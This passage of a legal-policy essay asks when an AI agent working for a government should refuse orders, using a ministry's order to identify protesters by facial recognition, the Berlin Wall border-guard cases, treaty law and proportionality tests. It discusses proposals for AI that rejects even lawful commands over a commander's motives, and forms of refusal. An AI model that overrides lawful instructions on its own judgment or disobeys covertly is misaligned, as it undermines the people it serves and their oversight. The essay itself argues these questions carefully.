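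In a passage that Judge Bratza quotes in his separate opinion in *K.-H. W. v. Germany*, the Federal Constitutional Court warned that an order can seriously violate human rights without its illegality being obvious to an ordinary soldier. The German courts therefore had to explain why it would have been obvious to this particular soldier, given his education and indoctrination. Article 33's presumption makes that inquiry unnecessary for genocide and crimes against humanity. Judge Loucaides, in the same case, considered Weylandt's killing a crime against humanity. If he was right, a guard who did the same today could not rely on superior orders before the International Criminal Court.

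These rules require a subordinate only to recognise when an order is plainly criminal, such as an order to murder or torture, and not to take part. He does not have to assess the merits of legislation or decide whether his government is legitimate. Nobody prosecuted K.-H. W. for failing to mutiny, sabotage the watchtower or help Weylandt across the river.

The GDR's criminal code also distinguished between orders a soldier had to refuse and orders he could refuse. Under Article 258, a soldier was criminally responsible for obeying an order only if it manifestly violated international law or a criminal statute. But he committed no crime by refusing an order that would in fact violate either, even if the violation was not obvious. If he refused and was wrong about the law, he lost that protection. A model specification could similarly require an agent to refuse plainly criminal orders and allow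 it to question orders of doubtful legality.

The face-matching order would not meet the threshold for mandatory refusal. It rests on a valid statute and contains no mention of violence, and police compare faces with official records for many ordinary purposes. A clerk who carried it out would have little reason to fear prosecution. If the ministry added that it wanted the addresses so its officers could kill the protesters at home, the order would be plainly unlawful regardless of the statute. Without such a statement, an agent that used only this test would match the faces, though it could ask questions first.

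### From soldiers to machines

The requirement that an order be plainly unlawful protects subordinates from prison for mistakes about the law, and it protects armies from soldiers who argue about every command. An AI agent does not need the first protection, but governments still need the second, especially when many offices share one model. The fact that an agent cannot be imprisoned therefore does not by itself justify a lower threshold for refusal.

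The black-flag test also relies on a person's conscience reacting. A model's responses depend on its training, so a ministry that could retrain it might remove its tendency to refuse far more thoroughly than the GDR removed its recruits' reluctance to shoot. The German courts could say that even an indoctrinated person would have seen that the shooting was wrong. A developer cannot assume the same of a model and would have to test it on sample orders before selling it.

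Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that future military AI should refuse some commands. They note that countries already differ on when soldiers may disobey. The United States allows disobedience only when an order is clearly unlawful, whereas Germany requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. For machines, they propose "robot rules of engagement", a series of checks, each made by a separate component. The system would keep verifying the target and reassessing whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also check for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation, and could reject even a lawful order for that reason.

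This goes well beyond the rule for soldiers. A machine that rejects lawful orders because it distrusts the commander's motives is supervising the commander, and it could easily be wrong about those motives. Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error automatically. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max fleet in 2019. Refusal is also unlike an anti-stall system, which takes control of the aircraft rather than declining to act.

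Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, worry about the opposite danger, that machines will use force whenever the law allows it. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. They object that those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but do not require it, and a person can always decide not to shoot. They cite George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier he could lawfully have shot ran past holding up his trousers. They therefore want a person to be able to intervene in each decision to attack.

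A ceiling based on human rights law would not replace this kind of mercy, because it would stop only orders that cross a legal line. A developer could program an agent to spare people at random, but a government could not rely on it and nobody would call it compassion. Human discretion can also do harm, and Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the argument that soldiers act out of anger and cruelty as well as pity. Their own case supports keeping people involved in grave decisions. It also applies to police work, where a clerk might recognize a neighbour in the protest footage and leave her name off the list.

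Shany and Shereshevsky quote Peter Asaro, who argues that justice depends on human reason and that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." If Asaro is right, an AI agent should not decide whether an order violates the ICCPR. But an agent that carries out a doubtful order has in practice treated it as lawful, so Asaro's argument favours handing doubtful cases to people over having the agent obey by default.

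### Forms of refusal

The mildest response is to ask for the legal basis of an order before acting on it. At the East German border this question would have been awkward to answer, because the leaders had issued secret orders that differed from the published statutes. The interior ministry could easily answer it by citing the protest statute, so the agent should also ask what the list is for and who will receive it. The agent should keep the answers so that a court can later see what the ministry claimed.

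If the order is plainly unlawful, the agent should decline and state which part of the order it will not carry out and which rule it is relying on. If it has already matched some of the faces, it should report that too. Giving reasons has a drawback, since an official who learns that the word "protest" caused the refusal may leave it out next time.

An AI agent must not disobey in secret, though the Berlin judges suggested a way for the guard K.-H. W. to do so. They observed that he could have fired into the water without fear of punishment, because nobody could have traced the bullets' path below the surface. That was a humane suggestion for a young man who had reason to fear his superiors, but an AI agent faces no such danger and has no comparable excuse for hiding its refusal.

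When the agent is unsure, it can refer the order to a human and wait, but this helps only if the human is independent of whoever gave the order. A guard who referred his orders upwards would eventually have reached the National Defence Council, whose decisions the orders were based on. For the same reason, the face-matching order would have to go to someone outside the ministry, and in an urgent case that person has to be available at night.

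The most drastic response is to withdraw the service. The company should make this decision, because a model that stopped all work for a ministry over one order would be pressuring the government, which goes further than declining to take part. Withdrawal also stops the ministry's lawful work, including searches for missing people. A company would have better grounds to withdraw if officials repeatedly gave plainly unlawful orders, or if it discovered that they were disguising such orders.

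## Which norms bind which states: ratification, reservations and peremptory norms

The German courts could rely on the ICCPR against the leaders of the GDR because their government had ratified it in 1974, but the treaty did not yet bind the GDR when K.-H. W. shot at the swimmer in 1972. If an AI agent judges orders by a treaty, somebody likewise has to find out whether the government giving the order ever accepted that treaty, and on what terms.

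### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Signing a treaty usually commits a state to very little. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end that duty by announcing that it will not join. Four governments that signed the statute of the International Criminal Court later notified the UN that they would not join: the United States and Israel in 2002, Sudan in 2008 and Russia in 2016.

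A state accepts the obligations of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) by ratifying it. The government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same effect. The treaty begins to bind a new party three months after the deposit. Oman acceded on 10 November 2025, so its interior ministry's orders have had to comply with the treaty since 10 February 2026.

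From then on, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars the state from using its own statutes to excuse a breach. Its courts may still be unable to apply the treaty. A treaty has direct effect if people can rely on it in a national court without a further statute. Dutch courts give direct effect to treaty provisions that are precise enough, and Article 94 of the Dutch constitution requires them to set aside a statute that conflicts with one. British courts apply a treaty only after Parliament passes an Act giving it effect, and Parliament has never passed one for the ICCPR. A Dutch protester could therefore ask a judge to set aside the face-matching statute under Article 17 of the ICCPR, while a British protester would have to rely on other law, even though both states owe the same duty.

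A state can also join a treaty without accepting all of it, by making a reservation when it joins that excludes or alters the effect of certain provisions. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Article 120 of the Rome Statute forbids all reservations, while the ICCPR has no rule on them.

About a hundred states have attached statements to the ICCPR. Many of these are not reservations, such as Argentina's explanation of its Covid lockdown, and a government may call a reservation something else. When Algeria ratified the ICCPR in 1989, it "interpreted" the article on equality between spouses as leaving the foundations of its legal system intact. Portugal and the Netherlands answered that this was really a reservation, and an unacceptable one, but agreed that the treaty would still apply between them and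 Algeria. Their objections did little for Algerian wives, because Algeria owes equality in marriage to people in Algeria, and the Dutch government loses nothing if Algeria fails to provide it.

### Who has joined, and who is leaving

The ICCPR had 175 parties in March 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. Palestine is a party but not a UN member, so nineteen of the UN's 193 members are outside the treaty. China, Cuba, Comoros, Nauru, Palau and Saint Lucia have signed but not ratified. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore and Myanmar are among those that have done neither. Membership is poor evidence of how a government behaves, since Iran, Russia, Syria and North Korea are all parties.

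The ICCPR has no withdrawal clause. North Korea tried to leave in 1997, and the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of every other party. The Human Rights Committee then concluded in General Comment 26 that international law does not permit a party to withdraw, and North Korea is still listed as a party.

Fewer states belong to the Rome Statute. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Rome Statute and other agreements* lists 125 members. The United States, China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and Israel are not members, and more than half of the world's people live in non-member states. A member can leave simply by giving a year's notice. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, while South Africa and the Gambia gave notice in 2016 but later revoked it.

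Withdrawals from the ICC accelerated in 2026. Hungary cancelled its planned departure in May, but Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) lists seven other governments that gave notice that year: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and, on 20 November, Tajikistan. All seven remain members until their one-year notice periods end, and must still cooperate afterwards with cases that began before they left.

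The states leaving the International Criminal Court have different reasons. Mali's notice complained of "the exploitation of the Court for political purposes" (United Nations, *Mali*, 2026). Chad's foreign minister said that an American official telephoned his government on 23 July and asked it to reconsider its membership (Quell, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, 2026). Chad gave notice four days later. The United States has been campaigning openly for members to leave, and in October it imposed sanctions on the whole court (Human Rights Watch, *ICC*, 2026).

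If an AI agent applied the Rome Statute only to member states, the statute would stop limiting Chad's orders to the agent in July 2027. The government would not need to alter the agent or even mention it for this to happen.

### The United States: bound, but not in its own courts

The United States signed the ICCPR in 1977 and ratified it in 1992, with five reservations, five understandings and four declarations. In one reservation, it kept the right to execute people for crimes committed before the age of eighteen. In another, it accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as the US Constitution already prohibited such treatment. In a third, it declined the duty to outlaw war propaganda and the advocacy of hatred, because American law protects much of that speech.

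None of the US reservations to the ICCPR excludes privacy or peaceful assembly, so if a US federal agency gave the face-matching order, Articles 17 and 21 would bind the United States as they bind the Netherlands. But the protesters could not enforce those articles in American courts, because the United States declared Articles 1 to 27 "not self-executing", meaning that they have no direct effect there. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), US drug agents had arranged the abduction of a Mexican doctor, who cited the treaty's ban on arbitrary arrest. The Supreme Court accepted that the ICCPR bound the United States internationally but held that it created no obligations that federal courts could enforce. The protesters also could not complain to the Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints.

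Even without the declaration, the protest statute could prevail over the treaty in an American court. US courts treat treaties and Acts of Congress as equals, so the later one applies if they conflict. The United States would then breach the treaty even though its officials correctly followed domestic law.

An agent that follows only domestic law would therefore give the ICCPR little weight in the United States. An agent that applied the treaties a state has ratified would test the order against a commitment that the United States made but did not let its own judges enforce. Some readers will see this as holding a government to its word. Others will answer that the Senate attached the declaration precisely to prevent this use of the treaty inside the country. The declaration addresses what courts may do, but it leaves the international obligation intact.

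### China: signed, but not ratified

China signed the ICCPR on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it, so its only obligation regarding the treaty is a signatory's duty not to defeat its object and purpose. It would be hard to argue that a single order to identify protesters, or even a statute allowing many such orders, defeats that object and purpose, because China could still ratify the treaty and apply it later.

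The ICCPR does not generally bind China, but it does cover Hong Kong and Macao, where it applied under British and Portuguese rule and where China agreed to keep it in force. Articles 17 and 21 would therefore apply to a protest in Hong Kong but not to one across the border in Shenzhen.

China has ratified other human rights treaties. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core treaties, and about 80 per cent have ratified four or more, according to UN figures cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026). China joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1992, and Articles 15 and 16 of that convention protect children's peaceful assembly and privacy in wording close to that of the ICCPR. An agent that applied only the treaties China has ratified would have to treat a seventeen-year-old in the crowd differently from her nineteen-year-old brother.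 It could not reliably tell their ages from the footage, and finding out by matching their faces to the register would be the act in question.

### Who decides whether a reservation is valid

Eleven European governments objected to the American reservation on executing young offenders. Even if they were right that it was invalid, the legal effect of its invalidity is unclear. The United States might have been bound by the whole article on the right to life, by that article without the disputed part, or by none of the treaty.

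States usually protect their interests under a treaty by objecting to one another's reservations. In General Comment 24 (1994), the Human Rights Committee considered this system unsuitable for human rights treaties, because a state has little incentive to object when the people affected live elsewhere. The Committee therefore claimed the task of deciding whether a reservation is compatible with the ICCPR. It said an incompatible reservation would generally be "severable", meaning that the state remains a party but loses the benefit of the reservation.

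The United States replied in March 1995 that its reservations were an essential part of its consent, and that severing them might cause its whole ratification to fail. It also denied that the Committee had authority to give binding interpretations of the treaty. The United Kingdom replied in July. It accepted that the Committee had to form a view on reservations to do its work, but not that this view could settle the matter. It also rejected severance, arguing that a state whose reservation is fundamentally incompatible with the treaty does not become a party until it withdraws the reservation.

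The disagreement is about consent. States make treaties by agreeing to them, and a government that joined with a reservation did not agree to everything in the treaty. The Committee's supporters can answer that the government also wanted to be a party to a human rights treaty, and cannot have meant to join while depriving the treaty of its content. Both sides are guessing whether a government that could not have both would give up its reservation or its membership in the treaty.

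A case from Trinidad and Tobago shows the practical risk of severance. In 1998 the country left the protocol on individual complaints and rejoined it on the same day, with a reservation that barred complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. One of these prisoners, Rawle Kennedy, complained, and in 1999 the Committee held the reservation invalid and agreed to consider his complaint. The government left the protocol again in 2000 and did not rejoin, so everyone in the country lost the right to complain to the Committee.

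The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, proposed a compromise in 2011. A state with an invalid reservation would be presumed to remain a party to the treaty without the benefit of that reservation, unless the state had shown that it would rather not be a party. The United States had already made a statement of that kind in 1995.

No American reservation covers the face-matching order, so the dispute over reservations does not affect it in the United States. The dispute could affect an agent that manages a federal prison and is ordered to keep a prisoner in isolation for years. If American courts allow such isolation, the reservation on cruel treatment removes the treaty objection, unless the reservation is invalid, as the Human Rights Committee told the United States in 1995. A developer would have to choose between the Committee's view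 of the reservation and the government's.

### Custom: rules without a signature

Some international rules bind even states that never ratified a treaty. Customary international law arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers need evidence of both the practice and the belief. A state can usually escape a customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming, but not if it stays silent.

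Frequent violations of human rights rules do not necessarily rule out a general practice of obeying them. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, reasoned that a state that breaks a rule still confirms it if the state defends itself by appealing to an exception or justification within the rule. Human rights lawyers similarly argue that the ban on torture survives its many violations because governments that torture almost always deny it and do not claim a right to do it.

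Customary law is harder to apply to privacy. In 2013 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the right to privacy in the digital age without a vote, and no government claims a right to interfere with privacy arbitrarily. But many governments openly conduct mass surveillance and call it lawful, so although a customary ban on "arbitrary" interference may well exist, state practice gives little help in deciding whether the face-matching order violates it.

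General Comment 24 lists the ICCPR rights that the Human Rights Committee considers customary. The list includes the bans on slavery, torture and arbitrary arrest, as well as freedom of thought and religion, but not privacy, expression or peaceful assembly. It is open to dispute because it treats a state's duty not to permit the advocacy of hatred as customary, although the United States had refused that duty two years earlier.

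### Jus cogens: rules that no state can escape

A few customary rules, called peremptory norms or jus cogens, have a higher status, and no state may exempt itself from them. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. Two governments could not, for instance, make a valid treaty to trade slaves. Article 53 defines a peremptory norm as one "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole" as allowing no exceptions. Only a later peremptory norm can change such a norm.

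The International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions set out how to identify peremptory norms. The norm must first be part of general international law, which usually means custom. A "very large and representative majority" of states must then accept that it allows no exceptions. One government cannot veto a peremptory norm, and a state cannot escape one through persistent objection or treaty reservations. For example, a state that rejects a treaty's ban on torture is still subject to the peremptory ban.

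An annex lists eight examples:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

The Commission called the list non-exhaustive. It compiled the list from norms it had called peremptory in earlier work, without applying its new test to each one. The United States and other governments criticized this method. A developer can cite the list as a careful statement by experts, but the list is not itself binding.

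The list of peremptory norms does not include privacy, expression, assembly, fair trial or a general right to life, although several of the listed prohibitions protect life in particular settings. These omissions are deliberate. The ICCPR lets states restrict privacy and assembly for good reasons, and it is difficult to call a right peremptory when the treaty that protects it allows exceptions.

Chad is one of the states now leaving the Rome Statute. When its withdrawal takes effect, the International Criminal Court will lose part of its power over future crimes there, but the prohibition of crimes against humanity will still bind Chad because it is a peremptory norm. The prohibition also binds the United States, China and every other state that never joined.

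### Three possible rules for an AI agent

A developer could have the agent apply only the treaties that the ordering state has ratified. This resembles treaty-following AI, except that the developer rather than the state would decide that ratified treaties count. The developer could instead have the agent apply the ICCPR to every state, whether or not it has ratified the treaty. The narrowest rule would apply only peremptory norms (jus cogens). The table shows what an agent would do with the face-matching order under each rule. "Test" means that the agent would assess the order under Articles 17 and 21 of the ICCPR, including their exceptions, before deciding whether to refuse.

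| Ordering state | Only ratified treaties | The ICCPR for all states | Only jus cogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (party, direct effect) | Test | Test | Match the faces |
| United States (party, no direct effect) | Test | Test | Match the faces |
| China (signed only, protest on the mainland) | Match adults' faces; test for children under the children's convention | Test | Match the faces |

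A rule that the agent refuses only orders that violate jus cogens has the strongest legal basis, because no government can claim to be exempt from those norms. But this rule would not protect the protesters in any of the three countries unless the order changed. If the ministry told the agent to identify protesters of one ethnic group, the prohibition of racial discrimination could apply. If it wanted the names in order to torture people, the agent should refuse in all three.

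If an AI agent applies only the treaties a state has ratified, the company behind it has a good answer to the charge that a private company is overruling a legislature. The state made the promise itself, and the company is only declining to help break it. But protection then depends on each government's past choices. A government that never joined the ICCPR gets a more obedient agent than one that did, so the rule disadvantages states that joined. The rule also takes work to maintain, because the agent needs a current record of ratifications, reservations and withdrawals, and has to identify which government is really giving the order.

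A rule that applies the ICCPR to every state removes these gaps. It protects protesters in Shenzhen and Singapore as well as in Rotterdam, and a developer can train the agent on one text. Companies already have some reason to adopt this rule, because the UN Guiding Principles use the ICCPR as a benchmark for business conduct whether or not the host country has ratified it. However, the agent would also apply the treaty in the nineteen UN members that are not parties to it, and China, for example, could reasonably object that a foreign company was holding it to rules it never accepted.

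A developer could combine the rules by having the agent refuse to help with breaches of jus cogens everywhere and test other orders against the ICCPR in the 175 states that have joined it. In the remaining states, the agent could apply the same test as company policy, but it should then describe its refusals accurately. An agent that declines the order in Shenzhen can cite its developer's published policy and the treaty whose wording the policy uses, but it should not tell the ministry that the ICCPR binds China there.

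## Permitted limits on rights: the proportionality test and the margin of appreciation

The ICCPR lets states interfere with most rights if they have a good enough reason. An agent that tests the face-matching order against Articles 17 and 21 therefore has to decide both whether the order interferes with privacy and peaceful assembly and whether the state's reason is good enough. The objection that human rights law is vague is mainly about the words that govern these exceptions.

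### Which rights have exceptions

A limitation clause sets out when a state may restrict a right in ordinary times. Derogation suspends a right for the length of a public emergency. Even then, a state may not suspend the rights listed in Article 4 of the ICCPR, which include the right to life, freedom of thought and religion, and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment.

Governments may still limit some of the rights that they can't suspend in an emergency. Under Article 18 no government may dictate what people believe, but a state may restrict how they practise their religion, for instance by enforcing fire regulations in a temple. Article 6 prohibits only "arbitrary" killing, so police may shoot a gunman to save his hostages. Article 7's ban on torture has no exceptions of either kind. In a 1992 comment reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, the UN Human Rights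 Committee states that the article's text "allows of no limitation". The Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) also rules out any restriction on holding an opinion, as opposed to expressing one.

| Right (ICCPR article) | Can an emergency suspend it? | Can a state limit it at other times? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from torture (7) | No | No |
| Religion (18) | No | Belief: no. Practice: yes, by law and if necessary for a listed aim |
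| Movement (12), expression (19) | Yes | Yes, by law and if necessary for a listed aim |
| Assembly (21), association (22) | Yes | Yes, by law and if "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim |
| Privacy (17) | Yes | Yes, unless the interference is "arbitrary or unlawful" |

The aims that can justify a limit differ slightly from right to right. National security can justify a limit on assembly, but Article 18 does not list it, so a ministry cannot justify closing a mosque under that article on national security grounds alone.

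Article 17 does not list the aims that can justify interfering with privacy, and the word "arbitrary" gives little guidance by itself. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about a Tasmanian law against sex between men, the Human Rights Committee held that an interference with privacy must be proportional to the end the state seeks and necessary in the circumstances. The test for privacy is therefore much the same as the test for rights with limitation clauses.

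The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which legal experts drafted, give more detail about emergencies than the treaty does. They do not bind states, but lawyers often cite them. Under the principles, an emergency must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. Unrest that poses no grave and imminent threat to the nation is not enough. The state must proclaim the emergency and immediately tell the other parties to the treaty which provisions it is suspending and why.

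Proclamations of emergency and notices to the UN are public, so an agent could check whether a state has suspended a right without judging proportionality. If the ministry claims that an emergency excuses the face-matching order, but the state has suspended neither Article 17 nor Article 21, the agent can set the claim aside. If the state has suspended both, the agent would still have to ask whether listing everyone at a peaceful protest is strictly necessary. The Siracusa Principles do not treat the national authorities' judgment on that question as conclusive.

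### The test, step by step

Outside an emergency, a court reviewing a restriction on a right usually asks five questions, and the restriction is unlawful if it fails any one of them.

The first question is whether the restriction has a basis in law. The law must be in force, and people must be able to find and understand it, so a secret decree would fail. The protest statute is valid and probably passes, though a court might object if its wording is too vague.

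Next, the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim. The face-matching order fails here as issued, because the ministry has not said why it wants the names. The Siracusa Principles place the burden of justification on the state, so the agent does not have to supply an aim for the ministry. Suppose the agent asks, and the ministry replies that it expects violence at next week's march and wants to know who might take part. Public safety is one of the aims in Article 21, so the test continues.

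The measure must then be suitable, meaning that it helps advance the aim. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, cites a German law that made falconers pass a shooting examination. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the rule down because the examination did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry. Few measures are so ineffective. A list of names is suitable because it might help the police a little.

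Necessity is harder to satisfy. If two measures would work about equally well, the state must choose the one that interferes less with the right. Germany once banned sweets made of puffed rice, such as Easter rabbits, because shoppers might take them for chocolate. The same court held that a label would have protected shoppers just as well. The interior ministry could similarly put more officers on the route of the march, or search the footage only for people it already suspects of violence. Many courts would find the order unlawful at this step.

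If the ministry shows that no less restrictive measure would work, the last question is whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right. In a case about cigarette packets, the German court found that compulsory health warnings interfered only slightly with the manufacturers' freedom to trade, and that the dangers of smoking were a very strong reason to require them. It called it obvious that the warnings were justified. A total ban on tobacco would have interfered seriously with that freedom, and the answer would have been less clear.

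### The weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, turned this last step into arithmetic. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, writes it as follows:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

Here *i* is the right that the state restricts and *j* is the aim of the restriction. The top line measures the case for the right, and the bottom line measures the case for restricting it.

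- $I_i$ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and $I_j$ is how seriously the aim would suffer without the measure. Each can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the abstract weights of the right and the aim, meaning their importance apart from the case. The right to life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. The scale is again 1, 2 and 4, and equal weights cancel out.
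- $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. An assumption can be reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or merely not evidently false (1/4).
- $W_{i,j}$ is the result, the weight of the right relative to the aim in this particular case.

If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the aim prevails. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the state.

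The intensity values double at each step so that interferences become much harder to justify as they grow more severe. A finer version has nine steps, with values from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street would score 256, the highest possible result.

The table applies the simpler scale to the face-matching order, assuming the ministry has passed the first four steps. The values are illustrative.

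| | Privacy and assembly (*i*) | Public safety (*j*) |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness, *I* | 4: the list identifies everyone at a political protest | 4: people could be badly hurt |
| Abstract weight, *W* | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability, *R* | 1: the matching is certain to expose people | 1/2: the warning of violence is plausible but unproven |
| Product | 8 | 4 |

The result is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so the agent declines. Suppose an official then argues that the interference is only moderate because the marchers showed their faces in a public street. $I_i$ drops from 4 to 2, the result drops to 1, and the agent matches the faces, even though the protest, the footage and the threat have not changed.

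If the police find messages planning an attack, $R_j$ rises from 1/2 to 1 and the result again drops to 1. This is much less worrying than the official's relabelling. The verdict changes because of new evidence, which is how the test is supposed to work. The vagueness objection applies to the relabelling, where the verdict depends on the choice of an adjective.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected, in a passage that Alexy quotes, that because no rational standards exist, weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Alexy answers that the numbers in his formula stand for statements, such as "this interference is serious", which people have to defend with reasons. That is a fair answer for a court, which publishes its reasons, but it also means that the formula cannot justify a decision by an agent that has no good reasons for its labels. Thomas Riehm complains that Alexy's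 way of forming the scales is not transparent, and the same complaint would apply to an agent that reported only "2" to the ministry.

The formula can be flawed without the test being flawed. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account only partly matches the German court's practice and is a poor fit for its decisions finding statutes unconstitutional.

### How courts choose the labels

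Judges rely on context when they choose between "moderate" and "serious". Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* examines a German case that resembles the face-matching order. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a local court let the police in North Rhine-Westphalia collect records on about 5.2 million people and search them for possible terrorists. The profile was a Muslim man aged 18 to 40 who had studied in Germany and had ties to certain countries. A Moroccan student who fitted the profile complained.

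The Federal Constitutional Court classed the interference as serious because the search covered a huge number of people, many of whom had done nothing to arouse suspicion. The search also used sensitive information, including religion, and could stigmatize those it picked out. The court held that a general fear of terrorism could not justify such a serious interference, and that the police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger.

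Most of these reasons apply to the protest. The ministry suspects nobody in particular, and the list would reveal political opinions. An official who called the interference moderate would have to explain why the German reasoning was wrong or why a crowd in a square is different. The protest involves fewer people, but that probably isn't enough to make the interference moderate. The ministry's unsupported expectation of violence would also not amount to a concrete danger.

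The closest case to the running example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a banner. The police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and identified him in less than two days. A week after his protest they arrested him at an underground station. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

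Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that the police had used it, partly because the government offered no other explanation. They also accepted that the police had some basis in domestic law, but strongly doubted the quality of that law. One provision allowed the use of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could cover almost any court case.

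The judges assumed that Russia pursued a legitimate aim, the prevention of crime, and decided the case on whether the measures were necessary in a democratic society. They described facial recognition as particularly intrusive and noted that the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions. The measures were used against a minor offence by a man who had blocked nobody and damaged nothing. The judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression. In Alexy's terms, which the judges did not use, a serious interference served a light aim, which gives a result of 4.

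The face-matching order looks worse than Glukhin's case in one respect, since its targets are not accused of even a minor offence. But the ruling does not ban all facial recognition at protests, because the judges declined to decide whether the technology is justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as ruling out blanket use against protesters unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. A ministry with a carefully drafted statute could argue that it has met that condition. The judgment also quotes the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who reported in 2020 that police should use existing recordings of an assembly only to identify suspects in serious crimes. The face-matching order would be hard to reconcile with that limit, even under a well-drafted statute.

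The ministry would find more support in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which concerned bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. Bulk interception collects the messages of many people who are under no suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may use it to protect national security, but ruled against the United Kingdom because its safeguards were inadequate. A government minister had authorized the interception instead of someone independent of the executive, and the warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use.

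So the European judges have accepted mass surveillance in principle but condemned the identification of one man carrying a cardboard figure. The two rulings can be reconciled because the judges in *Big Brother Watch* considered the interference with privacy fairly slight when computers first collect messages, and more serious as analysts select and read them. Most messages never reach an analyst. The face-matching order would give officials the name and address of every person the agent could identify, so it goes straight to the most intrusive stage. If the interior ministry authorized the search itself, the order also lacks independent authorization, as the British system did.

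### How much to trust the national authorities

The European Court of Human Rights leaves states some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation, instead of deciding every question afresh. It explained why in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex, and an English court had convicted him of obscenity. Although the book was on sale in much of Europe, the judges found no violation of his freedom of expression. They reasoned that Europe had no uniform idea of morals. They also held that national authorities knew their own societies better because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", but kept the power to overrule them.

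The margin of appreciation is wide for morals and national security and narrow for political speech. It makes the outcome of the proportionality test harder to predict, because the outcome depends on how strictly the judges choose to review the restriction as well as on the facts.

The UN Human Rights Committee once allowed states something similar. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), it gave the Finnish authorities a "margin of discretion" over public morals after the state broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. Nugraha (2021), in *From 'Margin of Discretion' to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination*, traces how the Committee moved away from this position. According to the meeting record, when members discussed a new comment on free expression, Mr O'Flaherty agreed that later decisions had superseded *Hertzberg*. In the finished comment, the Committee refused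 to assess freedom of expression by a "margin of appreciation" and required the state to show the precise nature of the threat in each case.

France's ban on face veils shows how this disagreement can affect a ruling. A 2010 law prohibits covering the face in public places, with a fine of up to €150. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a French Muslim woman who sometimes wore a full veil argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the law violated her rights. The court rejected most of France's defence, finding that a blanket ban went further than public safety required and that equality between men and women could not justify forbidding a practice that women like her defended. But it accepted that France could protect "living together", the idea that people in a shared space should be open to contact with one another. It gave France a wide margin of appreciation and upheld the ban by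 fifteen votes to two.

Four years later, in *Yaker v. France* and *Hebbadj v. France*, the Human Rights Committee found that France had violated the freedom of religion of two women whom French courts had convicted under the same law, and had discriminated against them. Article 18 of the ICCPR allows limits that protect the "fundamental rights and freedoms of others", and the Committee thought "living together" too vague to count as such a right. France had not identified anyone whose fundamental rights the veil infringed.

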